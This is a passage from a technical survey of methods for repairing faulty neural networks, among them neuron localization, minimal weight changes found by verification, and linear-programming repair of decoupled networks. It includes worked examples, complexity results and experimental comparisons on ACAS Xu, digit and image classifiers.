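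CARE selects the top 10% of neurons and runs a particle swarm search over their weights. The search minimises (1 − α)·U + α·(1 − accuracy), where U is the rate of bad behaviour and α sets how much accuracy counts. On the ACAS Xu network with the property 8 fault, CARE fixed all but 0.65% of 10,000 sampled counterexamples. For property 2 on another network, it fixed all the sampled counterexamples, but this does not prove that the network satisfies the property on every input.

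### Graphs of a prediction: DeepProv

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) compares how a network computes its answers on good and bad inputs. For each input, it builds a graph of the active neurons, labelled with their values and joined by the network's weights. It records how often and how strongly each neuron is active on clean images and on adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. It also trains a second network to tell the two kinds of graph apart, and scores each neuron by its influence on the second network's decision.

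DeepProv changes neurons' outputs without changing the weights. It sets neurons that are active only on adversarial inputs to zero, and moves the outputs of other selected neurons towards their typical values on clean inputs. It keeps a change only if accuracy under attack rises by more than clean accuracy falls.

On an MNIST network, this raised accuracy under FGSM, a simple gradient-based attack, from 5.9% to 73.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 97.7% to 97.1%. The same repair worked against PGD, a stronger gradient-based attack. But a repair based on Square, an attack that needs no access to the network's internals, left accuracy under FGSM at only 9.0%. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, Ben Hmida and colleagues needed a separate detector to decide which inputs should receive the changes. These repairs come without a proof, so another attack may still succeed.

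### Sharing the blame: Shapley values

Neurons act together, so the effect of one can depend on the state of the others. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over coalitions. Let v(S) be the violation when only the neurons in S have their faulty values. With n neurons, the share of neuron i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

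summed over all sets S that do not contain i. This is the average change when neuron i joins, over all orders in which the neurons could join.

In the small network, the faulty input is x = 1.5 and the reference input is x = 0.5, where a = 0.5 and b = 0. The violation is the distance from y to the range between −0.8 and −0.4.

| Neurons with their values from x = 1.5 | y | Violation |
|---|---|---|
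| Neither | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only a | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| Only b | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both | −1 | 0.2 |

If a joins first, it adds 0.7 to the violation. If it joins after b, it reduces the violation by 0.2. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0.25. b adds 0.4 if it joins first and subtracts 0.5 if it joins after a, so its value is −0.05. The two values add up to the actual violation of 0.2, which is attributed entirely to a, with b slightly offsetting a's contribution.

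A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ coalitions, so exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for real networks. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Deep SHAP, which approximates them in one backward pass. Its tool, SHARPEN, ranks the layers first, then the neurons within the most suspicious layers. It searches for new weights with CMA-ES, a method that samples candidates and learns which weights should change together.

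For backdoors, SHARPEN ranks neurons by how much their scores differ between the attacked network and a clean copy from before the attack. This limits the method's use, because anyone who still has the clean copy could use that instead. SHARPEN is much faster than CARE, however. On VGG16, a large image network, it took about three minutes and reduced the success rates of three backdoors by 87% to almost 100%, though accuracy fell by 11% in one case. CARE took 11 hours and reduced them by less than 2%.

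### Does localization help?

Sun and colleagues, who developed CARE, tested the premise by running the same search on different sets of neurons. The table gives averages over six fairness tasks, three backdoors and three ACAS Xu faults.

| Neurons changed | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness tasks | Backdoor success removed | ACAS Xu violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's choice | 61.9% | 1.5 points | 99.5% | 99.8% |
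| Largest gradients | 73.6% | 17.8 points | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| Random | 73.7% | 11.8 points | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| All | 67.8% | 20.1 points | 36.2% | 74.2% |

The neurons CARE chose were clearly better to repair than an equal number of random neurons on backdoors and ACAS Xu. On fairness, repairing random neurons removed more of the unfairness but lowered accuracy far more. The extra fairness doesn't justify the lost accuracy, since even a network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair.

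The comparison with all neurons is weaker evidence, because the search over all weights had only as much time as CARE needed and did not converge. The comparison shows that localization speeds up a swarm search, but not that changing all weights would give a worse result with enough time.

In a similar test of SHARPEN, repairing the highest-ranked neurons cut a backdoor's success rate by 99%, compared with 0.5% for random neurons and 0.05% for the lowest-ranked ones. For unfairness by race, the reductions were 91%, 36% and 17%. A different search method also removed most of the unfairness when applied to the neurons SHARPEN had chosen, so the result does not depend on CMA-ES alone.

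Arachne's test is less convincing because random selection, which never produced a repair, chose only one weight for each faulty input, while Arachne could choose several. In all three cases, each method's developers tested their own way of choosing and measured success on samples.

### From localization to proof

Among these methods, only nRepair returns networks proven to satisfy the specification over whole input regions. The others could provide this guarantee if they replaced retraining in SpecRepair's loop, which would make them sound but not complete. This might not save much time, since verification took 99.98% of nRepair's running time on ACAS Xu.

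Localization could also determine the variables for an exact solver. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method requires someone to choose a layer, and SHARPEN's layer scores could guide that choice. The solver would still provide the proof, so a bad choice could not produce a false guarantee, but it could rule out every repair, as choosing only q would in the small network.

Prophecy's rules could make the proof smaller. A verifier can prove that every input in a region A gives an output in B by proving that every input in A produces a pattern σ at a middle layer, and that σ always leads to B. If a repair changes only weights before that layer, the proof from σ to B remains valid, and the verifier has to recheck only the earlier part of the network.

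## The smallest weight change and how hard it is to find, from 2020

A search such as Arachne's produces new weights but does not show whether a smaller change would have worked. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that finds the smallest change to one layer that corrects a given list of inputs, and proves that no smaller change to that layer would correct them.

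### Weights as inputs

A verifier normally takes a fixed network and searches for an input that violates the specification. Goldberger and colleagues instead fix the inputs and search for weights. If only one layer may change, the layers before it still produce the same values, so the only unknowns are the weight changes. One can then build a second network that takes the weight changes as its inputs.

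Suppose the small network has to meet two new demands, which come from an example in Sotoudeh and Thakur:

- y(0.5) must be between −1 and −0.8. At present it is −0.5.
- y(1.5) must be between −0.2 and 0. At present it is −1.

Let the input weight of unit a change by s, the input weight of unit b by t, and the bias of b by r. The outputs at the two points are then

y(0.5) = ReLU(−0.5 + 0.5t + r) − ReLU(0.5 + 0.5s)

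y(1.5) = ReLU(0.5 + 1.5t + r) − ReLU(1.5 + 1.5s)

Together these formulas form an ordinary ReLU network with three inputs (s, t and r), four hidden units and two outputs. The old inputs, 0.5 and 1.5, are now weights. A verifier can search this network for values of s, t and r that meet both demands while keeping the total change |s| + |t| + |r| at most δ. It returns either a repair or a proof that no change within that limit works.

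A binary search over δ finds the smallest repair to within a small tolerance. In the example, the verifier finds a repair for δ = 4 and δ = 2 and proves that there is none for 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The search converges to 1.9, where s = 0.6, t = 1.2 and r = −0.1. If the bias of b has to stay at −1, there is no repair of any size.

This method is sound and complete for changes to the chosen layer if the verifier is. Each input to correct adds another copy of the changed layer and all the layers after it to the network being verified. Verification time can grow exponentially with the size of that network, so the method quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

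### Why the output layer is easier

No ReLU follows the output layer. If only its weights change, the hidden values at each given input are constants and the output is a linear function of the unknown weights. In the small network, y = q·b − p·a, and the two demands become

−1 ≤ −0.5p ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ 0.5q − 1.5p ≤ 0.

So p must be between 1.6 and 2, and q between 3p − 0.4 and 3p. The change is smallest at p = 1.6 and q = 4.4. The weight on a moves from −1 to −1.6 and the weight on b from 1 to 4.4, so the total change is 0.6 + 3.4 = 4.0.

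This can be written as a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The total change contains absolute values, which are not linear. The standard way to remove them is to add a variable for each weight, here u and v, and minimise u + v subject to −u ≤ p − 1 ≤ u and −v ≤ q − 1 ≤ v. To minimise the largest single change instead, one uses the same variable for every weight.

Goldberger and colleagues state that a linear program can minimize only the largest change to any single weight, and they use a slower solver to minimize the total change. The slower solver is unnecessary once the desired labels are fixed, and Sotoudeh and Thakur use linear programs for both measures.

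Repairing the output layer is the easier problem, but its solution can be worse. Here the output-layer repair is more than twice as large as the hidden-layer repair, which is 1.9. It also moves y(2), which neither demand covers, from −1 to 1.2, while the hidden-layer repair moves it only to 0.1. Sotoudeh and Thakur later made hidden-layer repair a linear program too, by decoupling the units' on-off states from the weights.

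### Watermarks and a collision-avoidance fault

Goldberger and colleagues first used the method to test watermarks. A vendor trains a network to give an unexpected label to a secret input, the watermark, so that it can recognise copies of the network later. A customer who adjusts the network might remove the watermark, on purpose or by accident. The size of the smallest change that removes it measures how well it is protected.

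The experiment used a digit classifier that had one hidden layer of 150 units and was trained with 100 watermarks. It allowed changes to the classifier's 1,500 output weights. Removing a single watermark took a maximum change to any weight of 0.30 to 0.38, or a total change across all weights of 22 to 36, depending on the watermark. In the plotted example, minimising the maximum change altered almost every weight slightly, while minimising the total change altered one weight by a large amount.

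| Watermarks removed | Average accuracy, minimising the largest change | Average accuracy, minimising the total change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 25 | 9% | Not tried |
| 100 | 5% | Not tried |

A minimal change to the weights can therefore reduce accuracy a lot. Even when only one watermark was removed with a minimal total change, accuracy afterwards ranged from 56% to 97%.

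Goldberger and colleagues conclude that 100 watermarks are enough to protect this network, because removing them all makes it useless. The results don't quite support this, since they cover only the smallest changes, and a slightly larger change might remove the watermarks with less damage. In one run that minimised the total change, removing five chosen watermarks also removed 75 others without a significant loss of accuracy.

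Goldberger and colleagues applied their method second to the property 8 fault in ACAS Xu, using it in place of retraining in the counterexample loop and changing only the output layer. The first three repairs changed one or two weights by at most about 0.003. They stopped the loop after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggests the fault was not confined to a small part of the input region.

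### Changing several layers

If weights in two layers may change, the formulas contain products of unknowns, and the second network is no longer an ordinary ReLU network. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) avoids this by cutting the network in two at a hidden layer. Its tool, 3M-DNN, chooses new values for that layer's neurons. It then changes one layer in each part separately, so that the first part turns each faulty input into the chosen values and the second turns those values into the right answer. Cutting the network in more places allows changes to more layers.

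An example shows the benefit of changing more than one layer. A network gives one input the scores 11 and −11, but the second score should be higher by at least 0.1. The last hidden layer has the values 10 and 1. The smallest one-layer repair changes an output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21. But the value 10 comes from an early weight of 0.01, whose effect a later layer multiplies by 1,000. Setting this weight to zero turns the 10 into 0, and changing another output weight from −1 to 1.1 then completes the repair. The total change is 0.01 + 2.1 = 2.11.

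This is not the smallest two-layer repair either. Raising the early weight to 0.045 turns the 10 into 45, and the output weight changed in the one-layer repair then only has to move from 1 to about −1.05, for a total change of about 2.08. 3M-DNN can miss such repairs because the middle layer can take infinitely many values. It searches a grid of them and returns the best repair it has found when time runs out. Every repair it returns corrects the network on the given inputs, but may not be the smallest.

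Refaeli and Katz tested the tool on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 units, comparing three ways of searching the grid. When correcting one image, the largest change to any single weight averaged 0.013 with greedy search, which always moves to the best neighbouring grid point, and 0.152 with random search. Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that also explores less promising moves, did about as well as greedy search.

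Changing a second layer helped very little. Across 2,000 repairs of one image each, the average weight change was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with the output layer alone, and accuracy was 93.97% and 93.94%, respectively. The output-layer repairs usually took less than a minute, while the two-layer search had a limit of 1,000 seconds.

In a single test that allowed changes to three layers, the tool found a repair with a change of 0.25, larger than any of the 2,000 output-layer repairs. Allowing changes to more layers can't increase the true minimum for an image, so the search probably failed to find a good repair in the hour it had.

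### Solving for weights over a whole region

Both of these methods correct a finite list of inputs. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, gave the whole problem to a logic solver, in the form

there are weights w such that, for every x in X, N(x; w) is in Y.

If the solver finds such weights, the repaired network meets the specification on the whole region, without a loop of counterexamples. If it proves the statement false, no values of the chosen weights can make the network meet the specification. The solver, Z3, can handle products of unknowns. But its algorithm can take doubly exponential time in the number of variables, so the repair lets only one or two weights change at a time.

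The experiments used two classifiers with two inputs each, one with 22 parameters and the other with 162. The specification required one class for every input in a diamond-shaped region around a chosen point. A second constraint preserved other behaviour by requiring the network to classify a minimum number of training points correctly, such as 1,500 of 1,562.

For the larger network and one specification, the solver tested 107 weights separately. It found a repair for 48, proved that no repair existed for 44, and reached its ten-minute limit on 15. The tests took more than five hours in total.

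Cohen and Stricman compared their best repairs with a loop that verifies the network and retrains it on points from the specified region. They measured accuracy as an average over training points, test points and random points labelled by the original network.

| Network | Specification | Logic solver, best repair | Retraining loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 parameters | First region | 99.3% | 97.3% |
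| 22 parameters | Second region | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| 22 parameters | Both regions | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| 162 parameters | First region | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| 162 parameters | Second region | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 162 parameters | Both regions | 99.6% | 96.1% |

The comparison favours the logic solver, because each of its figures is the best of many trials, while the loop ran once per case. The loop took about a minute or less, but the solver's trials could take several hours in total. The choice of weights also mattered a great deal. For the first region of the small network, the best repair with one weight reached 86.9%, compared with 99.3% for the best pair.

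### How hard verification is

These running times partly reflect how hard the problems are in general. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. For the question of whether a network meets a specification, the certificate for "no" is the on-off pattern of the hidden units at a counterexample. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find the counterexample. No one knows of a short certificate for "yes" that works for every network.

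Verifying ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in co-NP. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the opposite question, whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is co-NP-complete even for a network with one hidden layer and one output.

Comparing pairs of inputs doesn't put the problem in a harder class. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that checking monotonicity and checking that changing a protected attribute never changes the predicted class are both co-NP-complete. All of these results concern the worst case, so they don't contradict the success of current verifiers on ACAS Xu.

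In theory, networks with few inputs are easier to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) considers a program that checks every linear region in turn. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units, the number of regions grows no faster than n^(hd), which is polynomial in n when d and h are fixed. For ACAS Xu, the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, which is still far too many regions to check.

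Froese and colleagues also argued that no algorithm can do much better, because the exponent has to grow in proportion to d. Their argument relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm, verified with the proof checker Lean. The argument therefore no longer supports the lower bound, and a much faster method for networks with few inputs may exist.

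Other results by Froese and colleagues do not depend on the hypothesis. For example, they prove that computing the steepest rate at which a network's output can change is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The refutation also doesn't provide a faster verifier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

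### How hard repair is

Finding a one-layer repair for a list of inputs is in NP, because Goldberger and colleagues' construction turns it into a search for a counterexample. Repair over a region is different because even the right weights must still be verified on every input in the region, so the weights alone are not a certificate that a computer can check quickly.

Wurm studies whether changing at most k weights can make a network meet a specification over a region. If k is zero, this is ordinary verification, so repair is at least as hard as verification. The values the weights may take determine how much harder it can be.

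If the weights come from a finite grid, such as the numbers that an 8-bit format can store, the problem is in the class Σ₂ᴾ (Sigma-2-P). This class contains problems of deciding whether there is a choice such that, for every response, some quickly checkable condition holds. Here the choice is the weights, the response is an input, and the condition is that the network satisfies the specification on that input. Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes.

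If the weights can be any real numbers within given limits, Wurm places the problem in the exists-forall theory of the reals, written ∃∀ℝ. This class consists of problems that can be restated as "there are real numbers θ such that, for all real numbers x, certain polynomial equations and inequalities hold".

Repair over a region involves polynomials because the weights and the values they multiply are both unknown. In verification, a weight q is a known number such as 4.4, so its product with a value b is linear in b. In repair, q is unknown and b varies with the input, so q·b is a product of two unknowns. If earlier weights may also change, b already contains such products, and the degree of the polynomial rises with each layer.

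If the weights lie on a grid, one can avoid these products by guessing the weights first and substituting them as constants. Real-valued weights can't always be guessed this way. Suppose two successive layers use the same weight w, and the network must map 1 to exactly 2. Then w² = 2, so w must be √2, which is irrational and therefore not on any grid of fractions.

Wurm shows that multiplication alone can cause this jump, using networks whose units pass on their weighted sums without a ReLU. If the weights are fixed, linear programming answers the usual verification questions about such networks. But if each weight can vary within a tiny interval, as it might in faulty hardware, deciding whether some weights and some input produce a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. Narrowing the intervals doesn't make the problem easier.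 The proof relies on some weights being used in two places, and Wurm leaves open whether the result holds without this.

Wurm proves only that repair itself is no harder than the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ or ∃∀ℝ. He conjectures that it is complete for these classes, meaning it is as hard as any problem in them. Cohen and Stricman state that repair is Σ₂-complete but give no proof.

Wurm proves that detecting certain backdoors is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, and concludes that no method can always detect them with a polynomial number of calls to a verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. If repair on a grid is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete, as conjectured, the same reasoning applies to it. The counterexample loop would then need more than polynomially many rounds in some cases, even if every retraining step found the best weights on the grid.

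The choice between real numbers and a grid also affects what a proof of repair means. Wurm points out that repair tools often search over real numbers and then round the result. In the first repair of the small network, where y had to stay between −0.8 and −0.4, p had to be exactly 0.8. A binary computer can't store 0.8 exactly, so if only the output weights may change, the repair that exists over the real numbers can't be stored in binary.

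## Repairing one layer by linear programming, 2021

Finding the smallest change to a hidden layer is NP-hard in an ordinary ReLU network, even for a finite list of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by converting the faulty network into a more general kind that computes the same function, and repairing that instead. In the converted network, a linear program finds the smallest change to any single layer, as it does for the output layer of an ordinary network. The method also works for all the inputs on a line or in a plane.

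### The two roles of a weight

If the weight from x into unit b of the small network rises from 1 to 2, b becomes ReLU(2x − 1), and the slope of y to the right of x = 1 changes from 0 to 1. But b also switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, which moves the boundary between the linear regions. The weight therefore helps to set both where the regions lie and the output within them.

Repair is hard because the weights help determine where the regions lie. At x = 0.75, b is off, so a small increase in its weight has no effect on y. Once the weight passes 4/3, b switches on and y starts to rise. For this fixed input, the graph of y against the weight therefore bends at 4/3. A large network can have such a bend for every unit and every input in the list, and a solver may have to try exponentially many combinations of units being on or off.

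### Decoupled networks

A decoupled network has two copies of its weights. The activation copy runs as an ordinary network and determines which units are on. The value copy computes the output, and each of its units is on exactly when the matching unit in the activation copy is on. A value unit passes its input along unchanged when it is on, even if that input is negative, and outputs zero when it is off.

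Before the repair, the two copies have the same weights, and the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The repair changes one layer of the value copy and leaves the activation copy alone. As before, let s and t be the changes to the input weights of a and b, and let r be the change to the bias of b. The small network then computes

y = −(1 + s)x for x between 0 and 1,

y = (1 + t)x − 1 + r − (1 + s)x for x between 1 and 2.

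The boundary stays at x = 1 for all values of s, t and r, and the value of y at any fixed x is a linear function of the three changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove both facts for networks of any depth.

For a fixed input, the output is a linear function of the value weights in any one layer. The activation copy does not depend on the value weights, so changing them leaves the on-off pattern the same, and each value unit multiplies its input by a fixed 1 or 0. The layers before the changed one produce constants. The changed layer multiplies those constants by its weights, which gives a linear function of the weights. Every later layer only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so the output is still linear. If two layers could change, the output would contain products of unknown weights and would not be linear.

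The regions stay in place because only the activation copy determines them. All the inputs in a region share one on-off pattern, so the value copy is a single linear function of x there, whatever its weights are.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, had already used networks with two copies of the weights, called "masking networks". But they searched for repairs by changing one weight at a time, each time satisfying as many constraints as possible, so a repair could leave some constraints unsatisfied. The 2021 method solves for all the weights in a layer together.

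The method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. The value unit then uses the tangent line at the activation unit's input. For example, if that input is −1, the value unit computes tanh(−1) + 0.42(z + 1), where z is its own input and 0.42 is the slope of tanh at −1. Before the repair, z is also −1, so the value unit outputs exactly tanh(−1).

### Repairing a list of inputs

Write Δ for the list of changes to the chosen layer. Because the output is linear in these changes,

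N(x; Δ) = N(x) + J·Δ.

The Jacobian J has one row for each output and one column for each weight in the layer, and each entry is the derivative of that output with respect to that weight. This formula is exact for weight changes of any size in a decoupled network, whereas in an ordinary network it only approximates the effect of small changes.

The specification for each input has the form A·N(x) ≤ b, a list of linear inequalities. To require the digit 7, for example, one needs nine inequalities, each stating that the score for 7 is at least as high as the score for another digit. Substituting the formula for N(x; Δ) gives

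A·J·Δ ≤ b − A·N(x),

in which only Δ is unknown. The method collects these inequalities for all the inputs in the list and passes them to a linear-program solver, which minimises either the total change or the largest single change. The solver returns the smallest repair or proves that no change to that layer's value weights will work. All of this takes polynomial time.

The demands from the output-layer example were that y(0.5) be between −1 and −0.8, and y(1.5) between −0.2 and 0. For the changes s, t and r, the Jacobian is (−0.5, 0, 0) at x = 0.5 and (−1.5, 1.5, 1) at x = 1.5. The linear program has the constraints

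−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5s ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5s + 1.5t + r ≤ 0

The first line requires s to be at least 0.6. With s = 0.6, the second requires 1.5t + r to be at least 1.7. Using t alone achieves this with the smallest total change, because t counts one and a half times as much as r. The solution is s = 0.6, t = 1.133 and r = 0, for a total change of 1.733.

### The jump at a boundary

In an ordinary network, these weights would break the first demand, because b would switch on at about x = 0.47 and raise y(0.5) to −0.733. In the decoupled network, b stays off until x = 1. The table compares the repairs of the small network for these two demands.

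| Repair | Total change | y(0.5) | y(1) | y(1.5) | y(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Output layer | 4.0 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| First layer, ordinary network | 1.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| First layer, decoupled network | 1.733 | −0.8 | −1.6, then −0.467 | −0.2 | 0.067 |
| Decoupled repair copied into an ordinary network | 1.733 | −0.733 | −0.467 | −0.2 | 0.067 |

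The decoupled repair is the smallest that meets both requirements, but its output jumps from −1.6 to −0.467 at x = 1. In an ordinary network, the input to b is zero when b switches on, so y bends but does not jump. In the repaired decoupled network, the value copy's input to b at x = 1 is t + r = 1.133, and all of it is added to the output at once.

The jump does not break either demand, since neither concerns x = 1. It would break a global specification that limits how fast the output may change, because inputs on either side of x = 1 can be arbitrarily close and still have outputs 1.133 apart. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* lists the loss of continuity as a drawback of decoupling. In this example, adding the constraint t + r = 0 would remove the jump, but the total change would then be 7.4 and the repaired network would compute the same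 function as after the output-layer repair.

A polynomial-time method for repairing decoupled networks does not contradict the hardness results, because repairing a decoupled network is a different problem from repairing an ordinary one. Either kind of network can have a repair when the other has none. For example, if the bias of b must stay at −1, changing the other two first-layer weights cannot repair the ordinary network, but the decoupled repair above does not change that bias.

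Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give the opposite case, in which an ordinary network can be repaired but a decoupled one cannot. The output of a small network must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three inputs are in one linear region, so in a decoupled network their outputs stay on one straight line. The output at 3 is then the average of the other two, which is at most 0.45 and so below the required 0.5. An ordinary network can meet all three requirements by moving a bend in its function between the points. The method of Sotoudeh and Thakur is therefore complete only for repairs that change one layer of value weights.

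The repaired network also has to stay decoupled. Tao and colleagues note that storing both copies in full doubles the network's size, though storing the original network and the one changed layer is enough.

### From corners to whole regions

If the specification covers a polytope, the method first splits the polytope into the network's linear regions. Repair does not move these regions, and the repaired network is linear on each of them, so an inequality in the specification holds on a whole region if it holds at the region's corners. The method can therefore replace the infinitely many points of the polytope with a finite list of corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points, and apply the linear program for points to them. The result is still the smallest change to the chosen layer that satisfies the specification, or a proof that no such change exists. The reduction to corners requires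 a piecewise-linear activation function such as ReLU.

For the claim that y stays between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, the regions are the intervals from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5. The point x = 1 is a corner of both, and because the output may jump there, it needs a separate constraint for each side. Sotoudeh and Thakur handle this by computing the Jacobian at each corner with the on-off pattern of the region it stands for. The four constraints are:

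- At x = 0.5, −0.5 − 0.5s must be between −0.8 and −0.4, so s must be between −0.2 and 0.6.
- At x = 1 from the left, −1 − s must be within the same limits, so s must be between −0.6 and −0.2.
- At x = 1 from the right, −1 − s + t + r must be within the limits.
- At x = 1.5, −1 − 1.5s + 1.5t + r must be within the limits.

The first two constraints force s = −0.2, and the other two then hold with t = r = 0, so a single change of 0.2 is enough. The function has no jump this time, because the repair leaves b unchanged and the input to unit a is still zero where the unit switches on. These weights can be copied into an ordinary network without changing the function.

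Sotoudeh and Thakur find the regions with *SyReNN* (2021), a tool that computes them exactly on lines and planes. It can also map a network's outputs over a plane, which helps people find faults to repair.

### Misclassified photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method in three experiments, comparing it with fine-tuning, which is further training on the repair set alone. Ordinary fine-tuning changed all the weights and ran until every point in the repair set was correct. A cautious version changed only one layer, penalised large changes and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the repair set. They ran both versions with two settings on the image tasks.

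In their first experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which they cut down to nine classes. The repair set came from a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. In one of them, SqueezeNet labels a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. Before repair, it correctly classified 18.6% of the 752 photographs, compared with 93.6% of about 500 ordinary photographs used to measure drawdown. They repaired each of ten layers separately.

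| Photographs in the repair set | Drawdown, best layer | Drawdown, worst layer | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Time, best layer | Time, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 39.0% | 8.2% to 10.2% | 1 min 39 s | 5 to 9 min |
| 200 | 1.1% | 40.8% | 9.6% | 2 min 51 s | 12 to 27 min |
| 400 | 5.1% | 51.4% | 11.1% to 13.8% | 4 min 45 s | 34 to 69 min |
| 752 | 5.3% | 58.8% | 13.4% to 15.4% | 8 min 28 s | 82 to 153 min |

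With all 752 photographs, the method repaired seven of the ten layers, proved that two had no repair and ran out of time on one. Fine-tuning also corrected every photograph. Because the list is finite, running the network on each photograph is enough to confirm this without a proof. The linear program's advantages here are that it finds the smallest change and can show that a layer has no repair. Cautious fine-tuning caused no drawdown but never got more than 28% of the repair set right.

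Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the low drawdown to the smallest-change guarantee. This is doubtful, because the repair to the worst layer was also the smallest possible for that layer, yet it lowered accuracy by 58.8 percentage points. The choice of layer mattered more. Repairs to later layers generally did less damage, but the best layer in the table is the one with the lowest drawdown on the test photographs, which a user would not know beforehand. Trying all ten layers one after another took 4 hours and 10 minutes for the 752 photographs, longer than fine-tuning.

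The method also needs a lot of memory, because at each key point it computes the derivative of every output with respect to every weight in the layer. When Tao and colleagues tried it on two much larger image classifiers, with 60 million and 144 million parameters, it ran out of memory on repair sets of 50 images.

### Digits in fog

The second experiment used the lines from clean to foggy digits described earlier. The digit classifier had about 88,000 parameters and correctly classified 96.5% of clean test images but only 19.5% of foggy ones. 100 lines gave 16,024 key points, from about 80 linear regions on each line. Fine-tuning used the same number of random points from the lines.

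| Lines | Method | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Repair of layer 2 | 1.3% | 30.7% | 115 s |
| 10 | Repair of layer 3 | 5.7% | 32.1% | 1.7 s |
| 10 | Fine-tuning, small steps | 8.3% | 27.5% | 0.6 s |
| 10 | Fine-tuning, large steps | 56.0% | 4.2% | 0.4 s |
| 100 | Repair of layer 2 | 2.4% | 42.9% | 656 s |
| 100 | Repair of layer 3 | 5.9% | 46.0% | 18 s |
| 100 | Fine-tuning, small steps | 3.2% | 60.0% | 1.6 s |
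| 100 | Fine-tuning, large steps | 31.4% | 37.7% | 3.1 s |

With ten lines, provable repair generalized slightly better than fine-tuning, but with 25 or more, fine-tuning with small steps generalized better by 11 to 14 percentage points. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this advantage slight and say that it comes with higher drawdown. However, the drawdown was higher only in comparison with repairing layer 2. Compared with repairing layer 3, fine-tuning with small steps had lower drawdown and also generalized better.

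Fine-tuning was less reliable, though. With a large step size and 50 lines, it never converged, and the resulting network was hardly better than guessing. Linear programming doesn't require choosing a step size.

Provable repair guarantees the right digit at every point on all 100 lines, while fine-tuning was checked only at sampled points. Computing the regions on the 100 lines took one second, so it would be easy to check a fine-tuned network at the corners of its new regions and keep it if they all pass. It would then have the same guarantee, although fine-tuning may not produce a network that passes.

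### ACAS Xu on ten planes

The third experiment addressed the property 8 fault, on which Goldberger and colleagues had completed only three repairs in several days. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten random planes through the input space that contain violations. The planes gave more than 150,000 key points, and the repair took 21.2 seconds, including 7 seconds for the linear program. The method repaired the output layer and proved that no repair exists for any other layer.

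To measure generalization, they collected 5,466 counterexamples from 12 other random planes. To measure drawdown, they used 5,466 inputs that the original network handled correctly.

| Method | Counterexamples fixed | Correct inputs broken | Violations at sampled points on the ten planes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | – | 3 | – |
| Provable repair | 5,176 (94.69%) | 0 | None possible | 21 s |
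| Fine-tuning | 5,250 (96.0%) | 650 | 181 | Stopped after 78 min |
| Cautious fine-tuning, last two layers | 5,466 (100%) | Under 1% | 10 to 50 | Under 3 s |

Both kinds of fine-tuning fixed more of the counterexamples on the other planes. Cautious fine-tuning fixed all of them and broke very few correct inputs. But both methods increased the number of violations on the planes used for training. The original network failed at only three of the sampled points on those planes, so it was already correct on most of the training examples, and fine-tuning does not guarantee that such points stay correct.

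### Why the repair stops at ten planes

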